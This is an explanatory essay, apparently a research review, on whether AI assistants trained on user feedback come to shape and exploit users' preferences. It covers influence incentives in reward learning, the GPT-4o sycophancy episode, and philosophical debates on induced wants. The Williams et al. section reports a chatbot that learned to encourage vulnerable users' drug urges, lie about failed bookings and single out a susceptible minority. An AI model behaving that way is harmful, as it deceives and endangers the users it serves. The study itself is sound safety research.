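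These results don't fit the assumption in Wei and colleagues' mathematical model that taste always moves toward what the system supplies. People with reserved assistants did move that way, but people with relationship-seeking ones moved slightly in the other direction, and no single adaptation rate β would produce both changes. However, the ratings measure taste only indirectly. Each person rated only one assistant, so the decline could reflect fading novelty and might not show up if people chose between the two styles.

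### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the motivation to seek it out. The two usually go together, but someone with an addiction, for example, may crave a drug they no longer enjoy much. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the assistant. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week that their conversations had ended, and they also asked how likely people were to seek AI companionship in the future.

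People with relationship-seeking assistants were about six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, than people with reserved ones. Sadness rose in every group, by 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster at higher doses. Participants felt less connected to the assistant and less understood by it as the weeks passed. At the end of the month, people with relationship-seeking assistants were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship, after adjustment for their initial intentions. A single session with the same assistants had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later. The five-minute experiments measured preferences immediately after the conversation, so they may not show lasting changes.

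Kirk and colleagues then found that liking and sadness both rose for 45.2% of participants. For another 23.0%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a reserved one, one additional person will show this pattern. When they compared relationship-seeking assistants and emotional topics with reserved assistants and political topics, the estimate was one additional person for every 11.

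"Dependency" is a strong word for this evidence. The classification counted only the direction of each trend, so even a very small decline in liking counted. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access, and people can be sad to say goodbye without craving more. Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend extra, unpaid time on a farewell conversation. Although 44% did, relationship-seeking assistants didn't get significantly more farewells overall than reserved ones. The difference in intentions to seek companionship is better evidence of wanting, because participants were asked about the future and the comparison was randomized.

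The effect of topic is harder to explain by learning alone. Like the personal conversations in the ChatGPT experiment, emotional conversations increased people's interest in turning to AI, by 7.5 points compared with political ones. But people did not come to find them more helpful. Their helpfulness ratings fell relative to those of political conversations during the month and averaged 4.3 points lower. If people wanted more AI companionship only because they had discovered how good it was, we would expect these ratings to rise. Learning therefore seems to explain a shift after one conversation better than a shift after twenty.

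People may also have learned that these conversations feel good, but not whether they have lasting benefits. Relationship-seeking assistants improved mood right after a conversation, but a month of using them had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

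The effect of refitting a reward model depends on which of these responses developers use as the training signal. If they use engagement ratings, the advantage the model assigns to a relationship-seeking style would shrink over time, which would weaken the feedback loop. The advantage might grow if they instead use how often people come back, or how much people say they want companionship. Other evidence also suggests that returning is a poor measure of benefit. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, people trusted flattering replies more and were more likely to return to them, The Transmitter reports. The same replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, according to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*.

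### What memory changed

In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving an assistant memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found it, or on their emotional and social health. Half of the participants had an assistant that received summaries of their earlier conversations, including facts about them, their preferences and emotions, and the advice it had given. They noticed the memory, rating how much the assistant seemed to remember them at 83.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.0 among participants whose assistant had no memory. If personalization itself changed what people wanted, this comparison should have shown it.

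Memory did make people see their assistant as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3.0 points, and made AI in general seem more conscious to them, by 4.5 points. Relationship-seeking behaviour had much larger effects on both, 14.5 and 11.0 points, even though everyone at a given dose had the same steering. It even made assistants without memory seem more personalized, by 13 points. A system's general manner, which is the same for all its users, may therefore change them more than its memory of each one does. This fits the ChatGPT election audit, in which memory altered answers only slightly.

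A personalized reward model could still have effects that this trial didn't test. The steering vector fixed the assistant's manner, so an assistant might remember that a user enjoyed its jokes but could not become much warmer in response. A reward model would adjust that manner to each user's reactions. On average, participants found a moderate dose, λ = 0.5, the most engaging, and that dose also produced the most attachment and the most interest in future companionship. Optimizing a reward model for the manner people rated highest would therefore tend to produce a manner close to the one that changed them most. Existing models are already not far from that manner. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 of them and found that the median one released in 2025 behaved like their assistant at a dose of about 0.28.

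### Opinions that change while people write

Writing assistants can change users' beliefs even when the user is making the argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

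People who wrote with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterward, 45% of the favorable-assistant group said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, so they weren't simply accepting text to finish quickly. Few noticed the slant; even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

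Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Science Advances* in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, on standardized testing, the slanted assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. It also influenced the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of its words. A list of the same arguments, shown before people started writing, had a weaker effect. The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers recorded opinions weeks beforehand, and people who used the assistant again moved toward its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Roughly three-quarters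 of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Half a point is an eighth of the scale's range, while the slanted video lists in Liu and colleagues' experiments moved opinion by at most a twentieth. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed, but writing might well have a stronger influence than watching. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, adjust their opinions to match it, or have the assistant's arguments fresh in mind. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

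Interviews and observations in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest that exposure to an assistant's ideas also plays a part. Writers accepted only the ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas they considered. The study can't establish cause and effect. If it is right, a log of accepted suggestions would look like a record of the writer's own views, even though a different assistant would have drawn out different views.

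### Errors that pass through a model

A feedback loop also requires a model that learns from people and then influences them. Glickman and Sharot (2024) built most of such a loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

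The network exaggerated the error because the answers were noisy. Suppose the labels are random, except that 53% of them are "more sad". The faces then carry no information about the label, so the network is right most often if it always answers "more sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained it on such labels, it did always answer "more sad". Likewise, an assistant that always sends the higher-scoring reply will encourage a user every time, even if the user only slightly prefers encouragement.

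Fifty new people then did the face task with the network trained on real answers. On each trial they gave their own judgment before they saw the network's, so a change in their first answers could not be copying. They said "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone, 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network, and 61.4% in the last. Another group saw other people's answers instead and showed no significant change, partly because those answers were less biased and partly because people trust an AI more. When the researchers described the network as another person, the share of "more sad" answers in the last block reached only 55.3%.

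In a task where participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. A biased algorithm influenced them as strongly as the accurate one, but they believed it had influenced them less. A public image generator also influenced people's judgments. After they saw its pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4%.

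These are changes in judgment, and the first two tasks have correct answers, which matters of taste do not. Glickman and Sharot also left open how long the effect lasts, and they did not retrain the network on data from the people it had influenced.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested the full loop, in which a personalized reward model shifts people's preferences and is then refitted to them. Kirk and colleagues changed people's intentions using assistants whose manner stayed fixed. Shi and colleagues measured a shift toward AI but did not train a model on it.

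Researchers could randomly assign writers to use either an encouraging assistant or an even-handed one for a month. All the writers would then choose between the same pairs of encouraging and critical replies, matched for quality and not labeled with an assistant's name. If a reward model fitted to these choices scored encouraging replies higher than critical ones by an average of 1.39 in the first group and 0.41 in the second, the assistant would have induced the difference of 0.98. Next, half of the first group would switch to an assistant that follows the reward model refitted to their choices, while the other half kept the original assistant. If the gap between encouraging and critical replies grew faster with the refitted model, the feedback loop between users' choices and the reward model would be amplifying the preference.

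The same experiment could help separate belief, taste and habit. If the writers' preference for encouragement faded once they saw evidence about which replies improved their stories, it was mostly a belief. If they knew that evidence and still enjoyed encouragement more than the comparison group did, their taste had changed. To test for habit, researchers could take the assistant away for a few weeks and see which kind of reply the writers asked for unprompted. Neither month-long experiment could measure habit, because the researchers required people to talk to the AI almost every day and so could not see how often they would have come back on their own.

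## Does training reward a system for changing its user's preferences?

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that the assistant with the refitted reward model strengthened the writers' taste for encouragement. The change could be a side effect, if encouraging replies score best with the writers' current tastes and reading many of them shifts those tastes. Or training might favor encouragement because writers who have come to want it are easier to please later. In that case training selects for the change in taste itself, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

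The influence is a side effect if the same behaviour would still score best with the user's preferences held fixed. If the behaviour pays off only because the preferences change, training selects for influence. In Wei and colleagues' loop, the system trained each round on what users had just chosen and gained nothing from how their taste would change afterward. The writer's shift from indifference to a strong taste for encouragement was therefore entirely a side effect, so side effects can be large. Selection adds another danger, because training can then favour replies that users dislike now if those replies make them easier to satisfy later.

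### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. Training looks for a policy that maximizes the average total reward over H steps, where H is called the optimization horizon.

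The reward function in an MDP never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where Θ is the set of cognitive states a person can be in, and each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The rule T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change both. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's judgment, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. If the writer learns that encouragement helps, θ changes, just as it does if the writer comes to enjoy encouragement for its own sake.

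Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it makes some sequence of the person's cognitive states more or less likely than a baseline policy of inaction would. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would have an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change the user. The definition identifies when successful training will change people, but we still need the fixed-preferences test to find out why.

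### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in an "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" one. His score for each action depends on his state when he judges it.

| Bob's state when judging | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
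| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so a developer has to decide which set to use at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, four of which resemble current practice.

Under a real-time objective, the system maximizes the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. If Bob starts in his natural state, the first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100. Over H steps the total is 100(H − 2), compared with 10H for doing nothing. With two steps that is 0 against 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. With three steps it is 100 against 30, and from then on the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy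 theorist and keep him one. Every conspiracy theory would give −100 if Bob's preferences stayed natural, so the policy scores higher only because it changes them, and training selects for that influence. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximize total clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A final-reward objective scores every step by the preferences Bob ends up with, replacing R_θₜ with R_θ_H. The first conspiracy theory, which Bob hated when he saw it, scores 100 because he is a believer by the end. Even with a horizon of one step, influencing Bob scores 100 and not influencing him scores 10. A chatbot would have this objective if its developers trained it on ratings that users gave at the end of each conversation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is similar, since people judge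 a reply after reading it, when its flattery or air of authority may already have influenced them.

An initial-reward objective scores every step with R_θ₀, the preferences Bob had at the start. The system then has no incentive to show natural Bob conspiracy theories, because doing so over ten steps would earn a total reward of −1,000, while doing nothing would earn 100. Developers use this objective when they fit a reward model once and then train a system with it over long interactions.

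A myopic objective counts only the reward from the current step, judged by Bob's current preferences. A system trained on it doesn't show conspiracy theories to natural Bob, because 10 is more than −100, but it keeps showing them to a Bob who already believes them. Most recommenders work roughly this way. RLHF does too if we count each complete reply as one step. It resembled the final-reward case earlier because we were following how the reader's opinion changed within a reply.

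This double classification suggests that the objectives correspond only loosely to real training methods. Carroll and colleagues assume, among other things, that the user's cognitive state can be determined from the system's data and that everyone's preferences change by the same rules. In practice, a reward model combines judgments from many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a blend would happen to balance a person's earlier and later preferences correctly, but they don't show how a particular commercial system would behave. Their numbers are also invented, and the same numbers could describe a trainer who nudges a tired person to exercise. This is one reason we can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is wrong.

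### Fitting the reward model first

A personalized reward model can be unsafe even under the initial-reward objective. Developers fit the model before deployment and then freeze it, so later changes in the user's preferences can't raise the score. But the best policy depends on when they fit it. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when they do, the best policy is always to show him more. If he later changes his mind for some unrelated reason, the policy will change it back, because the score still comes from his original preferences.

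Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, the entrenchment of the preferences a system learned first. In their example, developers fit a therapy chatbot's personalized reward model to a man called Charlie while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Charlie would have come to question those patterns, but the chatbot encourages them because he would have approved when the developers fit the model.

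Refitting the model regularly may not help, because by then the user may have changed in a way that confirms the old model. Suppose that even while the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, there is a 5% chance at each step that he is back in his natural state. If developers ask him at random moments to score both actions, 95% of his answers will come from influenced Bob. The average score will be 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90 for showing conspiracy theories and −94.5 for doing nothing. The refitted model will lead to the same behaviour as before, and the new data will appear to support it. Refitting would help only if natural Bob's answers received weight far out of proportion to their number, and nothing in the data singles them out.

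A system that maximizes a person's initial reward can also drive them away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. The system maximizes his initial reward by motivating him to become one. He then hates it, with a reward of −10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him because his former self would have wanted this. The system can therefore still change the person when the reward model is frozen, even though freezing it prevents training from gaining by changing the score.

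### Why long horizons favor influence

With real-time rewards, Bob's system needed three steps to recover the initial cost of influencing him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, θ₁ and θ₂. The person starts in θ₁, a particular action moves them to θ₂, and they can't return. There are finitely many situations, and nothing happens by chance. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step when the system follows policy π from situation s and cognitive state θ. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

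r̄(π, s′, θ₂) − max r̄(π₁, s₀, θ₁) > ε, for some ε > 0

then the real-time objective has an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. Here s′ is the situation just after the influencing action, s₀ is the starting situation, and the maximum is over all policies π₁ that never influence the person. In words, if the changed person can be kept even slightly more satisfied on average than the unchanged person, changing them eventually pays.

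The proof works because influencing someone loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain grows with every further step. Suppose the writer currently gives a thumbs-up to 7 replies in 10, but would approve of 9 in 10 after coming to prefer encouragement. If the assistant loses 20 thumbs-ups while producing this change, it recovers them over the next 100 replies, which a frequent user might get through in a few weeks. The theorem shows that such a strategy would score higher than leaving the writer alone, but not whether training would find it.

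The result also depends on comparing a person's satisfaction before and after the change, and Carroll and colleagues are doubtful about such comparisons. In another of their examples, natural users score inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while influenced users score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both kinds of user prefer inaction. Yet over ten steps, influencing the user nine times and then stopping gives a total of 185, compared with 50 for inaction throughout, because the influenced user scores both actions higher.

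The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, so subtracting 20 from both of the influenced user's scores would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The total score for influence would then be only 5, while the total for inaction would still be 50. Pairwise choices therefore contain no evidence about whether changed users are more satisfied. A reward model trained on them still gives its scores an overall level in each state, but that level is more or less accidental, and long-horizon training could teach a system to exploit it. Thumbs-up rates and return visits do have a meaningful level, so they can create an incentive to produce users who approve of more or come back more often.

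### Why short horizons are no cure

If training over long horizons rewards a system for influencing its user's preferences, developers might prefer to train it one reply at a time. This rules out strategies that need several steps, and it removes the reward for changing preferences now to earn more reward later. But it also leaves the later harms of immediately successful influence out of the reward.

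Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader gives an honest article a score of 5 and a clickbait article 8, but clickbait disillusions the reader, who from then on gives everything 1. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. A system that looks two steps ahead starts with the honest article, because an honest article followed by clickbait scores 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with clickbait scores 8 + 1 = 9. If it replans at every step with the same two-step horizon, it never shows the clickbait.

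The short-sighted system's influence on the reader is a side effect by the fixed-preferences test, since clickbait would score even better if the reader stayed trusting. A longer horizon discourages clickbait because the reader's loss of trust eventually lowers the score, but it makes things worse in Bob's case, where the change in him raises the score. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and add that longer horizons could also let a system discover how to make people compulsive users. Extending an assistant's horizon should therefore reduce flattery that users come to resent, but it could increase flattery that they come to want.

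### Incentives that a training method can reveal

It can also be difficult to tell what horizon a system really has. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can improve their performance by changing the data they will receive later. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can improve by learning to predict better or by making its audience more predictable. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learning method would not discover the behaviour even with unlimited training. Changing the learning method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the performance measure stays the same.

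Researchers tested this with a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns an agent 0.5 more reward in the current round than cooperating. But an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to maximize only the current round's reward, so the agents should have defected, and with a standard learning algorithm they did.

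The researchers then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the method regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own learning rule was still based only on the current round, but the outer selection step favored agents whose earlier choices had left them in a better position. Q-learning, a simple algorithm with no outer step, also kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because an agent that usually repeats its last choice gets high rewards whenever it cooperates.

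Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in any topic it placed at the top, and used the service more or less depending on how much they liked what they saw. Adding population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. It increased drift only once accuracy exceeded 60%, and below that level it caused less drift than ordinary training. The drift was built into the simulation, so the finding is that selection among recommenders can increase it and that the better predictors exploited it.

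Companies also select among systems. A team that releases two versions of an assistant and keeps the one whose users are happier a month later is running an outer selection step, even if it trained both versions one reply at a time. Carroll and colleagues describe another way a system can come to optimize over a long horizon unnoticed. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's session would last. If the company keeps retraining the predictor on the resulting sessions, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system approaches the policy that maximizes session length, even though it chooses one video at a time. An assistant that scores each reply by whether the user will still be subscribed next month would work the same way.

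### Learning processes that a system can steer

A system that keeps learning its reward function while it acts may also be able to affect which reward function it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions that would limit this.

A learning process is unriggable if the system's policy can't change the reward function it should expect to learn. At every point in the interaction, the average over all the reward functions the system might end up learning must be the same whatever it does next. As an example of a process that fails this condition, suppose a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal that parent recommends. The mother will certainly say banker, and the father will certainly say doctor. The banker's goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor's yields 1. A child who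 knows this and wants the highest reward will ask the mother, and so will be choosing a goal while appearing to learn one.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not alter. If μ is a way the world might be and h is the history of the interaction, then

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all possible μ

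In an uninfluenceable process, the history can change only the system's beliefs about μ. For example, if the child's parents are sure to agree with each other, asking either one reveals which goal is correct. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues show the difference with an agent that is about to play chess. Normally, a coin toss decides whether it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the colors. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

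The loop in which the writer's assistant learned from its users fails the weaker condition, because the assistant's starting mix of replies determined which taste it later learned. Meeting that condition might not be enough either. By analogy with the chess case, an assistant could leave the overall share of writers who want encouragement unchanged but influence which writers those are, so that each writer wants whatever is easiest to supply. A company that monitored only average preferences would not detect this.

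These conditions give a system opportunities to influence its user. Whether it learns to use them depends on the training objective and on how well the training method explores. For a myopic system like Wei and colleagues', a riggable process leads to side effects, but a system with a long-horizon objective can gain by steering the process.

### Training a language model on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test with language models. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to be safe. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which reacted to its replies with something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations that got the most positive and most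 negative feedback, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

There were four kinds of conversation, and the chatbot's behavior changed in each within a few rounds. When users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, it learned to encourage them. When their political questions revealed extreme views, it learned to agree. It also learned to lie to users who didn't know that the booking they had asked for had failed, and to leave out the risks when users were undecided about trying something harmful for the first time.

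In these runs every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the conversations about harmful urges with a more realistic population, in which as few as 2% of users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

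Training favors a chatbot that encourages harm only when talking to vulnerable users, however small a minority they are, as long as it can identify them. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of harmful encouragement, while the rest approve only of appropriate advice. A chatbot that always advises well gets 98% approval, one that always encourages harm gets 2%, and one that gives each group what it approves of gets 100%. The company would see approval rise by two points. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, since a chatbot actually trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

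Personalization gives a system the information it needs to use this strategy. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a memory feature could learn harmful behaviour that appears only with one user's profile, and they expect separate models for individual users to make the problem worse. By contrast, they note, a model usually has no information about paid annotators, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

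However, most of these results concern existing preferences. The conversations about urges and politics lasted for one exchange, and the simulated users wanted agreement from the start, so the same replies would still score best if we held their preferences fixed. In the failed bookings, the chatbot deceived users about a fact. The undecided users come closest to a case of training selecting for influence, because they rated the chatbot more highly after it changed what they decided to do and they enjoyed the result. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

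The researchers also tried to train the chatbot over as many as ten exchanges, which would give it more time to gain reward from changing a user. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not significantly more common than with one or two exchanges. This is only weak evidence against the long-horizon effect that Carroll and colleagues' theorem allows for, because the training method barely worked at that length. The short-horizon results were more robust, since harmful behaviour also increased when they trained Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

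The simulated users limit the conclusions in other ways. The researchers wrote the prompts that determined what those users would reward, so the experiments can't show how many real people would approve of encouragement to take drugs. They also can't measure how much a conversation changes what someone wants, because a language model playing an undecided smoker can't acquire a taste for cigarettes. They do show that ordinary training can lead a chatbot that almost always behaved well to find and exploit a small group of users who give this kind of feedback. For evidence from people, Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can make language models mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. That study supports the claim that training exploits human mistakes, but it concerns whether answers are correct, not what people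 want.

### What happened with GPT-4o

A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, changes to memory and fresher data may together have caused the flattery, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company also says that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

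Millions of real users supplied this feedback, which answers one objection to the simulations. But OpenAI's account is an early assessment, not a controlled comparison, and several things changed at once. The episode also doesn't show that training selected for changing users' preferences. Flattery could have earned approval from people who already liked it, and a few days was probably too short for OpenAI to learn from users whose preferences the update had changed.

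According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and introduce more personalization. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction lengthens the horizon. That should help if people tire of flattery. But a measure of long-term satisfaction that included return visits might still favour behaviour that changes users, as Kirk and colleagues' results suggested. OpenAI also tests new versions on small groups of users before release and compares their ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. The longer these tests run, the more they resemble the outer selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

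### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. An automated system that kept the text private flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Some users repeatedly asked whether a partner was abusive and accepted Claude's verdict, and others sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

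The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Users also gave above-average ratings when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude. They gave well below average ratings when they appeared to have acted against their values. These users often showed signs of regret, such as telling Claude that a message it had drafted "wasn't me".

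This difference resembles the problem with a final-reward objective. Like influenced Bob, someone who has adopted a false belief judges the conversation using that belief, so they have no reason to complain. Someone who regrets a message can report the harm only if they return to the same conversation and rate it. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn more about harms people notice than about harms they don't.

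Users chose whether to rate their conversations, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. We don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, so the comparison can't show that they approved because of the problematic parts. Sharma and colleagues also examined single conversations, so they couldn't track how a person's preferences changed over months. The study is therefore good evidence that approval is an unreliable guide to whether a conversation served someone's values, but weaker evidence that AI systems induce preferences.

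Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favor disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision or confirm a doubtful belief, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model to pick the best reply from samples of different sizes. The choice depends more on the reward model when the sample is larger, so if the model favored disempowering replies, their share among the winners should have grown with sample size, but it stayed about the same. The raw ratings might have led us to expect a strong preference for disempowering replies, but the model neither strongly favored nor discouraged them.

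Anthropic had trained this reward model to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and used it for all users. That may be why it didn't simply reproduce the pattern in the thumbs-ups. A reward model fitted to one person's ratings would follow those ratings more closely and might lose some of this resistance to that pattern. Dong and colleagues' individually tuned model similarly did worse on safety tests.

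## When does an induced preference stop being a legitimate target?

Suppose an experiment shows that the assistant induced 0.98 of the writer's 1.39. The company still has to decide whether the induced part is a legitimate target, meaning a preference that a system is justified in trying to satisfy. We can't determine that from its size. Economists and philosophers argued about similar cases long before chatbots existed, and the closest argument is about advertising.

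### Wants that producers create

The conventional defense of ever-higher output in rich countries was that people still had many unsatisfied wants. In *The Dependence Effect*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) objected that production creates many of those wants, passively when people see what their neighbors have bought and actively through advertising. He concluded that a want can't justify production if the production created it. He compared economists who ignore this to a man who raises money for hospital beds without noticing that the town's doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

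Galbraith concluded that a society that produces more may be no better off, because it also has more wants to satisfy. Similarly, suppose the writer approved of 7 replies in 10 in January and 9 in 10 in April. If the assistant caused the writer to want what it supplies, the extra approval doesn't show that the writer is better off, though the company might count it as an improvement.

The best-known reply to Galbraith is Friedrich Hayek's *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). Hayek agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and schools try to give children a taste for literature. If Galbraith's argument worked, Hayek wrote, it would prove that literature and the other arts have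 little value.

Hayek also conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity. He thought this was impossible, because each producer competes with many others and people learn from one another's example. Even someone who faced pressure from only one producer would soon see what their neighbors were choosing.

A personalized assistant weakens both protections. The writer may get most of their feedback from one assistant, in private, and never see the different replies that other writers receive. Still, the writer can switch to another assistant or show the story to a friend, and the experiments with people have found partial influence, well short of control. So neither Hayek's reply nor his concession fully covers the writer's case.

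Creating a want is also a separate decision from satisfying it once it exists. Galbraith's argument counts against using the writer's taste for encouragement to justify having created that taste, but it doesn't show that the assistant should refuse to encourage a writer who now wants encouragement.

### An addictive drug and a steady supply

A thought experiment in Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) makes this separation clearer. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire and the injection are neither pleasant nor painful, but going an hour without one would be very painful. You will always have an ample supply, and the rest of your life will stay the same.

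Most people would refuse the injection, but Parfit points out that some theories of well-being imply it would benefit you. A summative theory adds up a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the unfulfilled ones. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your standing wish not to be an addict counts for 1 each day. Over a year, the fulfilled desires add 3,650 and the unfulfilled wish subtracts 365, so the drug leaves you 3,285 ahead.

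The real-time objective in Carroll and colleagues' DR-MDP adds up reward in essentially this way, so Parfit's example suggests that such an objective can measure benefit poorly even when it records every desire correctly.

One possible repair is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because someone in great pain has a strong desire for it to stop, and would also prefer not to have that desire. Ignoring that desire would imply, absurdly, that the pain isn't bad for them. Parfit instead proposes counting only global preferences, which are about one's whole life, or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and would later prefer to be cured, so the theory no longer implies that the drug benefits you.

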